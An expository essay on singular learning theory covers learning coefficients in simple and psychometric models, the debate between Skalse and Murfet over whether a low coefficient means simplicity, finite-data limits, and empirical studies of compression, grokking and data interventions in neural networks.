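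With a single student, each question is a separate product model. If the true chance of a correct answer is not 1/2, the correct values of a_j and b_j form a hyperbola, and the question adds 1 to the rank. If the chance is 1/2 and only one of a_j and b_j is zero, the question also adds 1 to the rank. If both are zero, it adds 1 to S and nothing to the rank. Each question therefore contributes 1/2 to λ, so a test with M questions has λ = M/2. The multiplicity m is one more than the number of questions whose true chance is 1/2. For example, a ten-question test with six such questions has λ = 5 and m = 7.

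If all the true chances are 1/2, adding a second student removes the logarithms. K is then comparable to Σ_j a_j² Σ_i (b_j − θ_i)², where j runs over questions and i over students. The sum over students vanishes only if every student's ability equals the question's difficulty, which is a stricter condition than b_j = 0 was for one student. After a blow-up, the candidates for λ with N students are M/2 and (M + N − 1)/2. These are equal only when N = 1, so with more students λ = M/2 and m = 1.

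For other true distributions, λ depends on how many questions separate the students. A question separates the students if at least two of them have different chances of answering it correctly. A test with 20 questions and 100 students has 139 free parameters, so half the parameter count is 69.5.

| True distribution | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 questions separate the students | 69 | 1 |
| Only 5 questions separate them | 61.5 | 1 |
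| None do, and 8 questions have a chance other than 1/2 | 59.5 | 13 |
| Every chance is 1/2 | 10 | 1 |

In the first row, the model is almost regular. Its only redundancy is a change of scale, which multiplies every discrimination by some number and divides every ability and difficulty by the same number, and this lowers λ by 1/2. The large drop in the last row occurs because setting all 20 discriminations to zero makes the other 119 parameters irrelevant.

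In these formulas, n counts complete sets of answers, as if the same 100 students took the same 20-question test n times. Testing agencies usually collect more data by adding students, which adds an ability parameter for each new student. Suzuki and colleagues note that their results do not directly apply to that case.

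## Does a smaller coefficient mean a simpler model?

A smaller λ means a simpler model only relative to a parameterisation. More of the prior lies close to a function with a smaller λ, but a suitable parameterisation can give almost any function a smaller λ. In neural networks, solutions with a low λ are often ones that people would call simple, but the theorems do not imply this.

### The same lines, parameterised differently

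In y = abx, the functions 0 and 0.3x both have λ = 1/2, so λ does not rank them, even though the zero function has the larger multiplicity and the higher induced prior density.

In y = μ³x it does. λ is 1/6 if the true slope is 0 and 1/2 if it is anything else. This looks like a preference for simplicity, since the zero function is the simplest line there is. But consider

y = (μ³ + 0.3)x.

If μ can be any real number, this model contains the same lines as y = μ³x. When the true slope is 0.3, K = μ⁶/2, so the line 0.3x has λ = 1/6. When the true slope is 0, the correct μ is about −0.67, where the derivative of μ³ is not zero, so the zero function has λ = 1/2. Replacing 0.3 with another number gives the lower λ to a different line, and replacing the cube with a higher odd power p reduces that line's λ to 1/(2p).

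The next table gives the prior probability of slopes within 0.001 of each value, with all parameters uniform between −1 and 1.

| Mean of y | λ if the truth is 0 | λ if the truth is 0.3x | Prior near slope 0 | Prior near slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cx | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| abx | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| μ³x | 1/6 | 1/2 | 10% | 0.07% |
| (μ³ + 0.3)x | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.07% | 10% |

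K depends on the parameters only through the function they produce. V(ε) is therefore the prior probability of functions within ε of the truth.

This is consistent with the claim in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the local learning coefficient is invariant under reparametrisation. That invariance holds for smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses. The substitution c = μ³ has no smooth inverse, because the cube root has no derivative at 0.

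The parameterisation also affects prediction. The expected error is λ/n, so if the true slope is 0.3, the error is about 1/(6n) for the shifted cubic model and 1/(2n) for the unshifted one. If the true slope is 0, the two values are swapped.

### Skalse's criticism

In 2023 Joar Skalse, who had previously worked on why neural networks generalise, built a criticism of singular learning theory on this dependence. The argument has five premises:

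1. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and most of them predict badly on new data. Training usually finds one that predicts well anyway.
2. Networks must therefore have a bias towards functions of low complexity, and an explanation of generalisation has to account for that bias.
3. Singular learning theory proves that the Bayesian posterior increasingly favours parameters with low λ as data accumulate.
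4. This gives a bias towards simple functions only if low λ goes with low complexity. The theory does not prove that it does, and some models satisfy all the theory's assumptions but favour complex functions.
5. The theorem about prediction error does not fill the gap. With unlimited data, classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions. With little data, success depends on whether the prior implicit in the model suits the problems it meets.

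Skalse concludes that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. One could repair the explanation by assuming that a network's map from parameters to functions favours simple functions, and that simple functions have low λ. Skalse thinks both assumptions are probably true, but argues that they make the theory unnecessary.

For the fourth premise, Skalse uses a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all pass through the data point (1, 1). The constant function 1 is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse states that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

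All of these functions have the same λ. If the inputs take at least five different values, the data can determine the polynomial, and K is comparable to a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add up. Each contributes 1/2 whether its true value is zero or not, just as the slope does in y = abx, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1, so the prior favours x⁴, but only by a power of a logarithm.

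A small change, setting the mean of y to αx⁴ + β³, makes the example work as Skalse intended. Then λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 if the true mean is x⁴, and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 if it is the constant 1.

This bias also affects what the model learns from uninformative data. Suppose every input is 1, the true mean there is 1, and α and β have uniform priors between −2 and 2. After many observations, the posterior lies along the curve α + β³ = 1 and is spread evenly in β. About 8% of it has a constant term within 0.001 of 0, which makes the function nearly x⁴, while only 0.03% has a constant term within 0.001 of 1. The local learning coefficient for these data is 1/2 everywhere on the curve, because the functions on it all agree at the single input value. The values 2/3 and 1 require inputs that vary. So the fourth premise is true, although the original example does not show it.

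Skalse also doubts that the most singular parameters dominate the posterior in practice, and illustrates this with the loss min(|a|, |b|), which is not analytic but has the same zero set as the loss for y = abx when the true slope is 0. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, this loss is below ε on a fraction 2ε − ε² of the area, with no logarithmic factor. The part of that region with a and b both between −0.1 and 0.1 makes up about 10% of it, however small ε becomes. In the product model, the corresponding share tends to 100% as ε shrinks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their losses are not analytic either.

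λ depends on the map from parameters to functions, as the cubic models show, so a commenter was right to object that the theory does not ignore this map. But Skalse's complaint is that the theorems hold for every analytic map, so we cannot learn from them what is special about the maps of neural networks.

### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted that one can build models in which the more complex function has the lower λ. He replied that λ was never meant to measure the kind of complexity behind Skalse's intuition that 1 is simpler than x⁴. That intuition resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient measures how much information it takes, within a particular model, to improve a parameter that is already almost right.

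*Patterning*, which Murfet co-wrote, describes λ as the number of bits needed to halve the remaining error. In y = μ³x, halving K takes a sixth of a bit when the true slope is 0 and half a bit otherwise.

Murfet then separates two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can predict well, when criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, though it is uncertain whether large-n results apply to real data sets and whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about, which Murfet concedes the theory is far from answering. At best, the theory reduces this question to why λ and a related quantity, the singular fluctuation, are low for neural networks on natural data.

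Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also granted that introductory writing about the theory had let readers believe it answered the second question, and said that some people he had met believed this. At the time, Murfet valued the theory as a way to understand phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in what a network has learned, and the structure that emerges inside networks. Skalse agreed that the theory might well help there.

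They still disagreed about how to answer the second question. Skalse would study the map from parameters to functions directly. Murfet considered the link between λ and prediction error a real reduction of the problem.

Another participant gave a reason to expect low λ and simplicity to coincide in networks. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider network has spare units, which create extra redundancy at the correct parameters. In the tanh network with two hidden units, λ is 2/3 when the true function is zero, at most 5/4 when it is a single tanh unit, and 2 (half the number of parameters) when it needs two different units. So λ increases with the number of units the true function needs. Skalse accepted that such arguments could probably be turned into proofs, but pointed out that they depend on the assumption that the world tends to produce the functions that small networks compute.

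### What counts as generalisation

A similar dispute had already taken place in the comments on an introduction to the theory by Liam Carroll, who claimed in the title that neural networks obey Occam's razor. A commenter asked whether the theory could predict which activation functions work well. Carroll answered that it could not yet, although it did explain certain phase transitions in small networks.

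The commenter then objected that "Bayes generalisation error" was not what people normally mean by generalisation. The commenter also said nobody had shown that gradient descent reaches parameters with low λ, or that such parameters are good solutions. Carroll agreed that the connection with gradient descent was an open question, but defended the term because the error concerns predictions for new inputs.

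The error Gₙ is the expected log-loss on fresh data minus the lowest value any predictor could achieve, which is close to what practitioners measure with a test set. But Gₙ is the error of a prediction averaged over the whole posterior, whereas practitioners usually test a single trained network. For y = cx, the expected error is about 1/(2n) for the averaged prediction and about 1/n for one slope drawn at random from the posterior. In singular models, the expected error of a single draw depends on the singular fluctuation as well as on λ.

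Carroll later called Skalse's polynomial pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse expected the same for neural networks. On this point, they disagreed only about whether this correlation had been shown mathematically.

### How much data the limit needs

Even if networks with low λ were always simple, we might learn little from λ about a network trained on a realistic amount of data. This is the main claim of *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), the essay that gave 64 as the learning coefficient of a tanh network with 128 hidden units. The network's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the true function is again zero.

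The essay expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution, so K is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh units, the coefficients shrink roughly like exp(−C√k) as the degree k rises, for some constant C. With n observations, only coefficients whose squares exceed about 1/n can noticeably affect the likelihood, and their number grows like (log n)². Each contributes at most about 1/2 to the effective exponent, so an estimate of λ at sample size n cannot exceed a constant multiple of (log n)².

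The author conjectures that the estimate grows at this rate, which would make the free energy grow like (log n)³ instead of log n until n is large enough for the limiting behavior to hold. A sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, though the author warns that the sampling is delicate. By this reasoning, the estimate would reach 64 only at an extremely large n.

Correcting the limit from 64 to 5.65 removes most of the gap between the estimate and its limit. The author maintains that the main problem remains, and the scaling argument behind 5.65 supports this. That argument relies on all 128 input weights being smaller than about n^(−1/46). With a trillion observations, this threshold is still 0.55, which is not small. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10^46 observations.

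Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, was inclined to accept this for tanh but not as a general rule, because the argument depends on λ growing with the width of the network. In a linear network with one hidden layer, λ stops depending on the width once the hidden layer is wide enough, so the amount of data required to reach the limit need not grow exponentially with width. Gerraty added that the same is true if a softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and in some cases for ReLU networks.

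The linear networks discussed earlier support this. With one input, one output and 100 hidden units, the prior on the slope is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 3.3. The exponent estimated from the integral of exp(−nK) is already 0.496 at n = 10, whereas for y = abx it is only 0.33 at n = 100, because of the logarithm. Here, widening the network makes the exponent converge faster. The essay exempted models with around 20 parameters or fewer and highly symmetric tasks on linear models, so the softmax and ReLU cases are stronger evidence against its general claim.

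The essay also argues that exact singularities are fragile. Adding a small linear term to the cubic model, so that the mean is (μ³ + 0.01μ)x, changes the derivative at μ = 0 from 0 to 0.01. This raises λ from 1/6 to 1/2 when the true slope is 0, but the volume V hardly changes until ε is small. The exponent of V at ε = 1/n is 0.18 at n = 1,000 and reaches 0.48 only at n = 100 million. For a moderate sample, the model therefore favours the zero function almost as strongly as y = μ³x does, although its λ is the same as for y = cx.

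The essay treats the estimates that researchers compute from samples as measurements of volume at a finite precision. It objects only to reading them as the exponent of a singularity.

### Compression of language models

Studies of trained networks depend on such estimates. These studies use finite data sets and parameters found by gradient descent, so they do not test the Bayesian limit, but they can show whether the estimates correlate with anything that could reasonably be called complexity.

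*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) begins with a theorem about codes in which a sender first transmits an approximate distribution from the model and then the data, encoded with that distribution. The paper constructs such a code whose excess length over the ideal has the same leading terms in λ and m as the free energy. The code uses shorter descriptions for distributions that occupy a larger volume of parameter space, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that this measures simplicity relative to the model. In y = μ³x, for instance, specifying a slope of 0 to within 0.001 takes 3.3 bits, while specifying a slope of 0.3 to the same precision takes 10.4. In the shifted cubic model, the two lengths are reversed.

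The experiments used many training checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and recorded the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A model that needs fewer values is more compressible. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient, with R² = 0.98 for the models in the main comparison.

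This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real in models whose true λ nobody can calculate. But the fits leave out some checkpoints, and because the estimates rise during training, a strong correlation within one run is weaker evidence than the same correlation across unrelated models would be. An increase of 0.5 in the loss is also far from the limit ε → 0 that defines λ, though other thresholds gave similar results. According to the paper, the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

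The argument linking λ to rounding is less rigorous than the theorem about codes. The paper requires that a cell of the rounding grid have no more volume than the region of low loss, and argues informally that each of the d parameters therefore needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. For y = abx, this would be ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. But when the true slope is 0.3 and a = b = 0.55, rounding each parameter to the nearest grid value requires errors of order √ε, and so about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. The estimate is too low because the region is long and curved, so a square cell of equal area does not fit inside it.

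### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly until much later, when its accuracy on new data suddenly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* tracked the estimated local learning coefficient through this process. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with a squaring activation and learned to add numbers modulo 53. The researchers repeated the training with 100 random seeds.

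The estimate used only training data. It rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on new data climbed. The paper interprets this as a move from a complex, memorising solution to a simpler, general one.

A standard measure of curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, also peaked before the improvement and then fell. But once the network predicted well, the curvature began to rise again while the estimated coefficient kept falling. The two therefore measure different things, even if they follow a similar pattern during the transition.

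The evidence for the fall in complexity is the measurement, since the paper's formulas do not predict it. For these networks, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical general one. These figures are not directly comparable, because the range for the memorising solution counts only the output weights, with the input weights frozen, while the value for the general one counts both. The paper notes that a trained network may be less typical than its formula assumes and so have a lower coefficient.

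The final estimate also grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although networks of every width learned to generalise. Two networks can perform the same task well and have very different coefficients, so the raw coefficient does not measure the complexity of the task, and comparisons within one architecture are safer.

Whether the smallest coefficient picks out a mechanism people can understand is a separate question. Levine poses it for networks of this kind, which can add modulo p by combining waves of different frequencies. Levine considers a bounded region containing such a solution and asks for a proof or disproof that each active unit uses a single frequency in every exact solution there with the smallest local learning coefficient. The first nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

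### Changing which rule a network learns

*Patterning* goes beyond correlation by changing the training data. Transformers learned to classify sequences of parentheses as correct or incorrect. The training data left out incorrect sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could fit it perfectly either by checking that the parentheses nest properly or by just counting them. Testing a network on the omitted kind of sequence shows which rule it has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects those sequences.

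The researchers looked for training examples that would raise the local learning coefficient of one rule's solutions more than the other's, and added more examples of those types. They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted kind |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With examples meant to raise the coefficient of the nesting rule | 0.004 |
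| With examples meant to raise the coefficient of the counting rule | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned. It raised the coefficient for networks that used nesting and left it almost unchanged for those that used counting, and all 100 new networks learned to count. The second intervention shifted the results in the intended direction, but unexpectedly did so by lowering the coefficient for both rules, with a larger drop for nesting.

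Changing the data between these experiments changed K and the local learning coefficient of each solution, but it didn't make either rule simpler or more complex in any absolute sense. The results fit the idea that training favours the solution with the lower coefficient. They don't prove that the coefficient is the cause, because new examples also change the path gradient descent takes. The favoured rule also need not be the one the designer wanted. On the original data, most networks learned to count, which most people would consider the simpler procedure but which is the wrong one for recognising correct parentheses.
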